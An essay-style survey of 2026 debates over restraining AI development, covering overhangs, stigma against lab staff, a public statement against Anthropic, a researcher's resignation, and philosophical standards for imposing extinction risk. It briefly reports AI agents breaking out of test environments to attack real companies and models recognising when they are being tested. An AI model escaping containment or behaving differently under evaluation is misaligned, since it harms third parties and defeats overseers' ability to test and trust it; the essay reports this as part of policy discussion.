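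Joe Carlsmith takes overhangs seriously but still favours restraint. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), written in a personal capacity though he now works at Anthropic, argues that developers should at least build "the brakes", so that they can stop if the evidence gets worse. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and Carlsmith writes that their plan in those cases is in effect to die.

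An overhang can also be limited. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes controls on making and selling chips, which would leave less computing power waiting at the end of a pause. Developers could then resume in small steps, if someone had the authority to make them do so. But Carlsmith points out that inspectors can find a data centre much more easily than a new idea, so any chips that escape the controls become more dangerous as methods improve. An overhang therefore reduces the benefit of a delay, and possibly eliminates it if the delay is long and chips escape the controls. But nobody has shown that it usually does eliminate it. Grace complains about a habit of treating every such force as overwhelming, so that a delay that can't last forever counts as no delay at all.

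Shah's other objection, which resembles Alexander's, is that if public pressure leads to limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI, the limits will fall on the companies with safety teams. A sceptical company that says it is only making powerful tools will carry on. This objection is strong against boycotts and voluntary pauses but weaker against a law, which can apply to models based on how much computing power they use or what they can do in tests, whatever their developers call them. Some organisers of PauseAI want a pause only if a government enforces it on everyone. Such a pause would still not bind developers in other countries, and Carlsmith worries that a badly designed pause would let authoritarian governments gain ground. He also worries that an international body with the power to approve AI projects would concentrate control of the technology.

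Shah also had a more personal reason. His time was limited, and he thought he could do more good by improving alignment methods than by trying to prevent AI. This reasoning makes sense for someone with his skills, but it applies less to a lawyer or a politician.

### When seeking influence backfires

Carlsmith also fears that clumsy attempts at restraint will provoke a backlash. Richard Ngo had made a broader version of this point in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI. Ngo described the safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in companies and governments, prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries, and tries to keep some research and models from the public. Every advocacy group does some of this,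 but Ngo thought safety advocates did more of it because they felt great urgency, judged actions by their results and focused on elites.

Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, so they resist whoever would end up with more power. Ngo's examples of this resistance include suspicious press coverage, criticism of billionaire donors, arguments over whose values AI systems would follow, and the accelerationist movement, which wants AI developed quickly and openly. He expected these struggles to get harder as more people realised how valuable control over AI was.

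He recommended work that outsiders could see as legitimate, such as informing the public or designing protections against concentrated power. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people would start to worry as the evidence grew. In a later addition, he suggested that a change of attitude might help most. People who believe their job is to "ensure" that AI goes well have a reason to control anyone who might spoil their plan. He thought they should instead do things that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

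Ngo's argument applies to both strategies. Campaigning for a global ban is a bid for power, and so is founding a company so that careful people control AI, though the company is much harder to undo. One commenter later gave the post little credit, arguing that in the United States any issue that becomes prominent enough will divide the parties, however politely its advocates behave. That may be true of the parties, but Ngo's advice could still affect how many people outside party politics see the safety movement as a threat.

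### Should people who build dangerous AI face moral stigma?

Some activists think that politeness has already done too much harm. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, argues in *Anthropic delenda est* (the title adapts Cato's demand that Rome destroy Carthage) that it is evil for anyone to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent. Asked why she attacks Anthropic when other labs are worse, she answers that Anthropic has spread the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. She attacks the most careful lab because its reputation makes the whole race look respectable, while Alexander wanted to avoid shaming the labs because the shame would fall on the most careful ones.

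Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has made the general case for stigmatizing work at the labs. He argues that people judge other people, not incentives or game theory, so if safety advocates say that the labs may kill everyone's children and then go to parties with the staff, listeners will conclude that the advocates don't believe it. Miller also thinks that laws need moral support, because the police and officials who enforce them must be willing to act against rich and determined people. He credits stigma with helping to end slavery and to restrict landmines and biological weapons. He thinks that about a decade of friendly persuasion, including by people who took jobs at the labs, has failed. He would welcome back anyone who left a lab and told the public what they had seen.

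Other safety advocates agreed that the labs' work could be an atrocity but wouldn't call the staff evil. They argued that people can do terrible harm for ordinary reasons, and that someone who has been called evil has little reason to keep listening. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said he found critics' comparisons to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann abhorrent and became less willing to talk to those critics. Staff at the labs can also ignore strangers' disapproval fairly easily, since they have good salaries and colleagues who respect them.

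A campaign against AI scientists could also alienate the movement's most credible witnesses, since the public relies largely on these scientists to judge whether the danger is real. Critics of stigma compared it to militant veganism, which asks most people to condemn themselves. Supporters replied that the comparison fails because very few people build frontier AI. This is a good answer, but the weapons campaigns differed in two other ways. Everyone could see the injuries from landmines by the time campaigners stigmatised them, and the campaigns mostly targeted the weapons and the leaders who used them, not individual researchers.

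Stigma seems most useful when people can avoid it by behaving differently. Safety advocates who condemn a particular act, such as training a more powerful model after the current one fails a safety test, give a lab's staff a reason to refuse. If they condemn everyone who works at a lab, they treat a researcher who argues for a delay the same as one who argues against it.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

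*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), which is three sentences long, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people could lose control of such AI or use it to concentrate power. They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

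The Center for AI Safety organised it. The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the center joined a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks write in the center's newsletter that it led the effort. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The signers included safety researchers such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Geoffrey Irving, and Stephen Casper, who led the survey of the flaws in RLHF. Miller, Elmore and PauseAI's founder signed, as expected, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Other signers included Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer Grace's survey because he found its questions too gloomy; Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI; and many eminent people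 from other fields, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers disagreed on almost everything but were all alarmed by a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This closely resembles the backlash Ngo predicted. Safety researchers had founded a company to keep AI in careful hands, and both accelerationists and other safety researchers now saw it as a bid for power.

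Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out three charges from the announcement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as one of its main advantages.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules for which safeguards it applies, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

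Amodei has come close to conceding part of the charge about self-improvement. In his September essay he wrote that AI systems were starting to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that developers should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". The change to the scaling policy is documented, though people disagree about whether it made anyone less safe. Whether the lobbying charge holds depends on the details of each bill, and signers can agree to the Statement's phrase "self-serving regulation" while disagreeing about what Anthropic did wrong. Safety researchers may object that Anthropic wanted weaker rules than the public needs, while accelerationists tend to object that it wants any rules at all.

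Soares expanded the complaint about branding the day after the Statement appeared. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

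Anthropic does not seem to have answered the Statement directly by early December. It had defended itself against similar criticism in September, after Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy, which it said sets out when to slow development, though by then it had already dropped its commitment to pause on its own.

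Amodei's September essay gives a fuller defence. He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tried to show that a careful company could succeed, so that others would have to compete with it on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". The defence is consistent with most of what the signers say, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. The Statement does not say whether the world would be better off if Anthropic slowed down and its rivals did not.

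Many well-known safety researchers did not sign, but none seems to have published a reason. Some may have disagreed, some may have feared for their funding or access, and others may never have seen it. They would probably make a familiar argument. Defenders of Anthropic on safety forums have said that its critics are sabotaging one of the best chances of a good outcome, and have asked how a slowdown at one company would lead to a global stop. Eight days before the Statement, Hiscott and Hendrycks described the same split among safety advocates, between those who wanted to persuade developers to stop and those who wanted the most responsible developers to stay in the lead.

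### Does working inside a lab change what it does?

Much of the dispute depends on this factual question. Insiders who find a dangerous flaw before a model's release can still prevent harm. They can also speak with an authority that outsiders lack. Coxon's warning attracted attention because Coxon had worked on pretraining at two labs. Insiders at different companies can also act together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a letter asking the US government to prepare for a slowdown, two months before their leaders called for one. The letter may have encouraged the leaders, or both groups may have been reacting to the same progress.

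Some researchers believe that safety work is limited mainly by a shortage of good ideas and capable people. If they are right, a skilled safety researcher who quits will be hard to replace. This doesn't justify safety-minded people taking capabilities jobs in the hope of having influence later, because their work speeds up development from the first day and they may never gain that influence.

The best case against working inside the labs is that safety staff have changed how the labs build AI much more than how fast. Coxon's account supports this. Coxon said that people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were still "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). If that is right, more awareness inside a lab will not slow it down. Anthropic had more safety-minded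 staff and founders than any other lab, and it still gave up its promise to pause even if other labs did not. Having a safety team also helps the company recruit, reassure customers and sell shares.

*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) goes further and concludes that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk. It points out that lab leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and then sped up, and that the companies released more capable models within weeks of calling for a slower pace in September 2026. But a warning can be true even if the person who gives it doesn't act on it. The record since 2023 is good evidence that warnings alone change little. The September releases are weaker evidence, because the companies must have started training those models before they called for restraint.

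The labs could provide much better evidence by publishing how often safety staff asked to delay a release or stop a training run, how often the lab agreed, and how long the delays lasted. A lab that had accepted several expensive delays would have a good answer to Coxon. Without such a record, insiders tend to know only about the cases they were involved in, and outsiders hear mostly from people who have resigned.

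Two other factual questions matter almost as much. One is whether the frontier would move more slowly if the most careful lab stopped, or whether rivals would hire its researchers and take its customers. The other is whether public criticism makes a lab more careful or just more guarded. The answers probably differ between labs, perhaps between a small company that depends on idealistic staff and one with public shareholders.

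### The moral disagreement

Some people would disagree about cooperating with the labs even if they agreed on all the facts. Suppose everyone accepted that one researcher, by joining a lab, would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.9%. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, and someone who judges actions by their results would say the researcher should obviously join. Someone else might compare the researcher to a paramedic at an illegal street race, who may save a life but also helps the organisers to hold the race. Some people think it is wrong to take part in such a thing whatever the benefit, though they can still disagree about how much involvement is too much. Testing a lab's models from outside seems more acceptable than improving its products, and many kinds of safety work fall between the two.

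Soares takes a position that people on both sides could accept. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. A company would need to use its money and political influence to get rules that bind everyone, including itself. A safety researcher on its staff might say publicly what the company should stop doing, and decide in advance what would be a reason to leave.

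Amodei could reply that his call for a slowdown is an attempt to do this, and Soares could answer that a company worth $1.5 trillion could do much more. Even if Anthropic did everything Soares asks but kept building AI, it would still be putting people at risk without their consent.

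## May a developer put people at risk of catastrophe without their consent?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives". Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

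If Hubinger is right, Anthropic is helping to put billions of people in danger without asking them. Philosophers call exposing other people to a chance of harm *risk imposition*, whether or not the harm occurs. They disagree about when it is permissible, but at odds like Hubinger's, the only common standard that comes close to allowing it is simply weighing expected benefits against expected harms.

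### What Coxon claimed, and how people reacted

Coxon's accusation was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake, and said that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pushing ahead.

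Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, so his warning could have cost him money.

Other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He thought that nobody could yet reliably align such systems and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

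The post had more than 150 million views within about two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The same week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety (Fortune, 2026). Lichtenberg warns against treating the size of the audience as evidence, because repetition makes a claim seem more plausible whether or not it is true, and because most Americans had already turned against the industry's data centres by September.

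Several journalists found the post too vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, proposed no law and gave no example of managers who had ignored a warning. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing new about them. Vagueness is a fair complaint from anyone who has to write a regulation. But Coxon was saying that a lab can put everyone in danger even if it has not yet cut any corners, not that Anthropic had broken its own rules. Hubinger's estimate supports his claim.

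The computer scientist Cal Newport was angry for a different reason. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He thinks the real danger comes from a narrow kind of agent, with hacking tools, few safeguards and days to work unsupervised. Agents like this had broken out of test environments over the summer and attacked real companies. Newport argues that the labs could stop building them and lose almost no revenue, since most customers don't want them. He endorsed a boycott of both companies' consumer products and suggested that Congress might act next.

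Newport's position shows that people can condemn the labs without believing in superintelligence. He considers it reckless for developers to carry on if they sincerely think they may kill everyone, even if they are wrong about the technology. His remedy is harder to apply than he suggests, because labs run some of these agents to find out how dangerous a model is, and a lab that stopped entirely would lose some of its safety tests.

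### Three standards for imposing a risk

The oldest standard is to weigh benefits against harms. A decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tests this standard on a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas, so by this standard the manager should send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to, because sending him would be unfair to him.

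He has two main complaints about weighing. First, it adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to the same person, so a large enough profit for some people can justify any danger to others. Second, the best argument for it depends on repetition. If compulsory seat belts cut the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Chance can't even out when the possible harm is a nuclear war, or an AI system that kills everyone, because it can happen only once.

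A second approach starts from a right not to be endangered by other people. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm has to be before it stops violating anyone's rights. If even the smallest chance counts, nobody may drive a car through a town. A cut-off would avoid this, but a tradition in which stealing a penny violates a person's rights has no obvious place to put one. Hansson concludes that the right is real but can be overridden for good enough reasons, which leaves open what those reasons are.

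Hansson's own answer is fair risk-sharing. A rule that lets people endanger me only for my own benefit would ban strangers from driving, but if we may all drive, we all gain. We can also exchange different risks. I may live near a factory whose product I never use, while someone else lives near the factory that makes what I buy. Such a system could still be unjust, for instance if one class of workers took nearly all the danger and gained only slightly. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

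We could try to find fair rules by asking what everyone would accept. Requiring real people's unanimous consent would give each of them a veto, which would stop most of ordinary life. We could instead ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains that this has produced no agreement. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average prospects. Harsanyi's view would again require weighing risks against benefits.

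### What they permit when nobody can opt out

The usual ways of making a risk acceptable mostly fail for an AI system that might kill everyone, because people can't move away from it as they might try to move away from a chemical plant.

Weighing expected harms against expected benefits rules out no risk in advance. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A developer could still go ahead if the expected benefits were larger, and a technology that cured most diseases might save more people than that. However, weighing does not justify taking more risk than the benefits require. If Newport is right that people could have nearly everything they want from AI without its most dangerous forms, building those forms would be unjustified even by this standard.

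If people have a right not to be endangered, the developer must justify putting them at risk. The usual justifications are that the chance of harm is tiny, that the person agreed, or that the developer will pay for any damage. A 1% chance of death is not tiny, and most people have not agreed. Nor can the developer compensate anyone if nobody survives, even under strict liability, which requires a company to pay for harm however careful it was.

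Under Hansson's rule, the answer depends on how society arranges the risk and the gains. Extinction is an equal risk in one respect, because the developers and their families would die too. But driving is fair because people who accept risk from other drivers may impose similar risk in return, and AI development lacks this exchange. A farmer in Malawi gets no permission to endanger Anthropic's shareholders, who stand to gain far more than the farmer if all goes well. A developer could come closer to meeting the rule if everyone shared the benefits and people outside the company had some control over the danger, though a company can't arrange all of this by itself.

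### How small would the risk have to be?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible person would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release a new model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might put billions of lives at risk instead of four. Nobody knew the odds, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he might be endangering.

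Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. If a model had one chance in 10^30 of ending civilisation, he would not object, since crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world. One chance in a million is harder to judge, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, since philosophers still argue about how to weigh very small probabilities of very large losses.

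The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström doesn't give a figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is above 10%.

Even someone who agrees with Aaronson has to decide what the 2% covers. If each new model carries a separate, independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely dead than alive after 35 releases. Risk also accumulates across companies. If five developers each run an independent 5% risk, the total risk of catastrophe is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), though each developer can say that its own share is only 5%. The total would be lower if the risks were linked, for example if one unsolved alignment problem would make all five systems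 fail or none of them. A limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole industry over a period of time, and no single lab can keep the industry below it.

Industrial safety offers a comparison. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial plants, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that a plant may normally impose on any member of the public, whatever its benefits. Below that limit, operators must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until it reaches about 1 in a million. Hansson found that most proposals for how small a risk of death must be before it stops being a concern were 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and he found hardly any above 1 in 10,000. He stresses that these are the levels people accept, which may not be the levels they should accept.

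| Level of risk | What it refers to | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable yearly risk from a British plant | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Normal upper limit on yearly risk from a British plant | 800,000 |
| 2% | Extinction risk Aaronson would accept for AI | 160 million |
| More than 10% | Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk over a decade | More than 800 million |

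Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's estimate comes to a little over 1% a year, or about 100 times the British limit. The comparison is inexact because engineers can estimate the danger of a chemical plant from the records of many similar plants, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. But the British limit concerns the death of one exposed person, and a risk of killing everyone at once ought to face a stricter limit.

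Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, and that their tests can't show this. No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognises the test. Coxon told Axios that models "know when they're being tested" and that this had become routine. Testing also carries some danger, since a lab has to run a model to find out what it will do.

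The first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a precedent for going ahead without proof of safety. Some Manhattan Project physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and colleagues calculated that it almost certainly would not. A report published in 1946, which Häggström quotes, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". But the physicists based their calculations on a well-tested theory, and AI developers have no comparable theory to use.

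### Can eight billion people consent?

In medicine, a patient has to understand a risk and agree to it before a doctor may impose it. Häggström admits that this rule doesn't carry over easily to technologies that affect the whole world. Giving everyone a veto would make it impossible to build anything that affected many people, but anyone without a veto could not opt out and so would not have consented in the medical sense. He therefore asks for collective consent through democracy, which would require elections where AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. He saw neither condition met in 2025. A year later, in *Full speed ahead!*, he set the minimum at consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

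This is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't satisfy someone who believes in a strict right not to be endangered, because it would still endanger the minority against its will. Democracies do overrule minorities on risk, as when a government approves a nuclear power station that some people living nearby oppose. But those people can usually vote in that government's elections. American voters can choose a government that restrains American labs, but they can't consent on behalf of people in India or Brazil, and nobody can hold a binding vote of the whole world. A treaty between governments, after a real public debate, is probably the nearest substitute.

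Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to, but the labs don't know how large the risk is. One answer is to ask voters to consent to a procedure instead of a specific level of risk. They could agree, for example, to let a public body with access to the test results allow or forbid each large increase in capability. This is closer to how people accept the risks of flying, which very few passengers could calculate.

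### Rules for a developer who goes ahead

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after three years of alignment work, asks in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) what rules would keep a well-meaning developer from doing something terrible. He has in mind the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, many of whom stayed after it was clear that he would not get one. Saunders doesn't trust people in that position to pick whichever action seems likely to have the best results, because their information may be wrong and their colleagues may influence them more than they realise. He instead proposes eight principles to limit the damage when someone is mistaken.

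Two of them concern dangerous decisions. A developer should seek authority that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. It should also have overwhelming evidence of net benefit before imposing significant risks on others. Benefits ten times as large as the harms might be enough, but 1.1 times would not be, because the calculation could easily be off by more than that. Saunders thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. For eight billion people, that is eight million expected deaths.

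He also ranks the evidence a developer might offer. A theory good enough to calculate the risk would be among the best, but he doubts that AI will have one. A detailed safety argument that most scientists accept and tests support ranks next. The evidence is much weaker if a model did something dangerous in a test and its developers stopped that behaviour without understanding its cause. The weakest evidence is "vibes", where people have used the system a little and it seems fine.

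Four principles apply to a developer who races because it would be worse for someone else to win:

- **Have an exit strategy.** The developer should write down what would make it stop racing, such as a comfortable lead, and how it would stop.
- **Know how close the race is.** A rival that is close behind may have got there by copying, and might be unable to overtake.
- **Compare the dangers.** The developer should ask how much worse it would be if the rival won, and balance this against the risks of racing.
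- **Seriously try the alternatives.** Negotiation is cheap compared with a race, even if it seems unlikely to succeed.

The remaining two are to avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account, and to notice when you can no longer live up to your principles. In that case, Saunders thinks the safest choice is usually to leave. He began forming these ideas when OpenAI drafted its rules for dangerous models. The draft did not say whether the company would release a model in its highest risk category, and a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first lower the risk. But the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a model was safe enough.

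Critics of the principles thought that a tenfold margin would stop even honest and careful developers from doing anything important. They also pointed out that the public is not always a wise judge of technical questions. A lower bar might require developers to be strongly confident, perhaps 95%, that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for their own bias. That would still be a much stricter test than the labs now apply in public. By late 2026 their leaders were at least calling for an alternative to racing, as Saunders recommends. But Anthropic had given up its commitment to pause unilaterally, which was the closest thing it had to an exit strategy.

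### "A less careful rival would build it anyway"

This is the labs' main defence, and according to Coxon it is why people at Anthropic carry on. To test it, suppose that the existing developers would together create a 20% risk of extinction. A more careful lab enters the race and has an even chance of building the most powerful AI first. The risk falls to 16% if it wins and stays at 20% if it loses. The average is 18%, so the lab's entry cuts the risk by two percentage points and saves 160 million lives on average.

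Weighing harms against benefits excuses the lab provided it had no better option, and its alternatives included more than staying out and doing nothing. The founders might have reduced the risk more by putting the same effort into safety research that needs no frontier model, or into campaigning for laws. An existing company could also announce that it was closing because its product might kill everyone, which could change what governments and its rivals' employees do next.

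Someone who believes in a right not to be endangered will look at the lab's own share of the risk. The lab has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 16% chance of killing everyone, so there is an 8% chance that its own system causes the catastrophe. The rivals' share has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the lab still had no permission to impose the 8%. Critics of the labs compare this to murder, which does not become acceptable because someone else was about to try to kill the same person and was more likely to succeed. Defenders reply that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critics answer that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. Doctors may operate without consent if the patient is unconscious and will die without treatment, but the labs could try to ask most of humanity for consent.

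I find the surgeon a better comparison than the murderer in one respect, because the labs do not intend to kill anyone and everyone's chance of survival goes up in the example.

But that chance goes up only if the lab's figures are right, and the patient has no way to check them.

Hansson's rule requires the whole system of risk-taking to be fair. A race that a few companies run among themselves is not fair, even though everyone is better off with a careful lab in it than without one. A lab might be excused for joining an unfair system if it also does all it can to replace that system, for instance by supporting laws that would bind the lab too.

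All of this assumes that the lab knows the numbers, which are very hard to estimate. The 20% describes a world without the lab, which nobody will ever observe. Small errors can also reverse the result. The gain disappears if the lab is no safer than its rivals, or if its entry makes them hurry and their risk rises from 20% to 24%, which returns the average to 20%. The gain is only two percentage points, while experts' estimates of the risk range from under 0.01% to more than 20%.

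A lab could still collect evidence by letting independent evaluators compare its safety record with its rivals', asking forecasters with no stake in the company what would happen if it stopped, and checking whether rivals sped up after its releases. This wouldn't be enough to estimate the figures to within two points, but it might show whether the lab was making things better or worse.

History gives reason to doubt a lab's claim to be safer than its rivals. As Häggström notes, distrust of an existing lab led to the founding of OpenAI, then Anthropic, then xAI. Several labs can each be safer than the worst one, but they can't all be the safest, and each has investors and staff who would like to believe that it is. Häggström says the thought that someone else will do it explains the labs' behaviour but doesn't excuse it. I think that is fair when a lab has only its own word for the figures,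 but too strong if they really do favour the lab.

### Delay also costs lives

Caution also puts people at risk. Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that a well-aligned superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette.

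In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, average life expectancy rises when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when the risk is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

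Developers can also choose when to launch. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, would die during a year's delay. If we count only people alive now and assume that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, waiting another year is worthwhile when it cuts the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. At Hubinger's 10%, a year's delay that removed a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile, because it would cut the risk by one percentage point. At a risk of 0.5%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely.

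In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. Waiting is mostly unnecessary when safety improves very quickly and achieves little when it barely improves. He favours moving fast until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This plan works only if the developer can still pause at that point, which a race makes harder.

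The results depend heavily on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who includes all possible future people should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves future people out. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it might be part of a better one.

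Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, while a developer would be deciding for everyone. People would also accept different levels of risk. If superintelligence would add 20 years to each life, someone with 10 years left would gain years on average at any risk of extinction below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Many people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in return for a longer life, and Häggström thinks overruling them for their own good is paternalistic. Bostrom is still right that people would die because of a delay, so anyone who asks the world for consent should tell people about that danger as well as the risk of extinction.

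### Whose values are the labs using?

Weighing risks against benefits leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever does it, so the moral views of people inside the labs matter. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that too many of them are utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being no matter who has it. If AI systems turned out to have feelings, and could be happier than humans while using fewer resources, a strict utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them to one with humans. The essay doesn't claim that lab leaders want this, but it raises the concern that some would accept a risk of human extinction to keep such a future possible.

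The essay's numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, not survey results. He puts the share of AI professionals who are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior at about 10%, with another 5% comfortable because they expect it to be fitter to survive. For the views of lab leaders, the essay relies mainly on friendships, marriages and ties to effective altruism, which are poor evidence of what anyone thinks about extinction. Utilitarianism also doesn't explain the hurry, since Bostrom argued in 2003 that utilitarians should be extraordinarily patient. The essay replies that some utilitarians would not count it as a disaster if happy AI systems replaced humanity, so their patience might not protect us.

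The narrower charge, that the labs' staff are unrepresentative, is much easier to defend. In Bostrom's calculations, the best choice can be to launch now or to wait for millions of years, depending on whether future people count. A few thousand employees and investors have no special right to settle that question for everyone else, whatever their own views on it.

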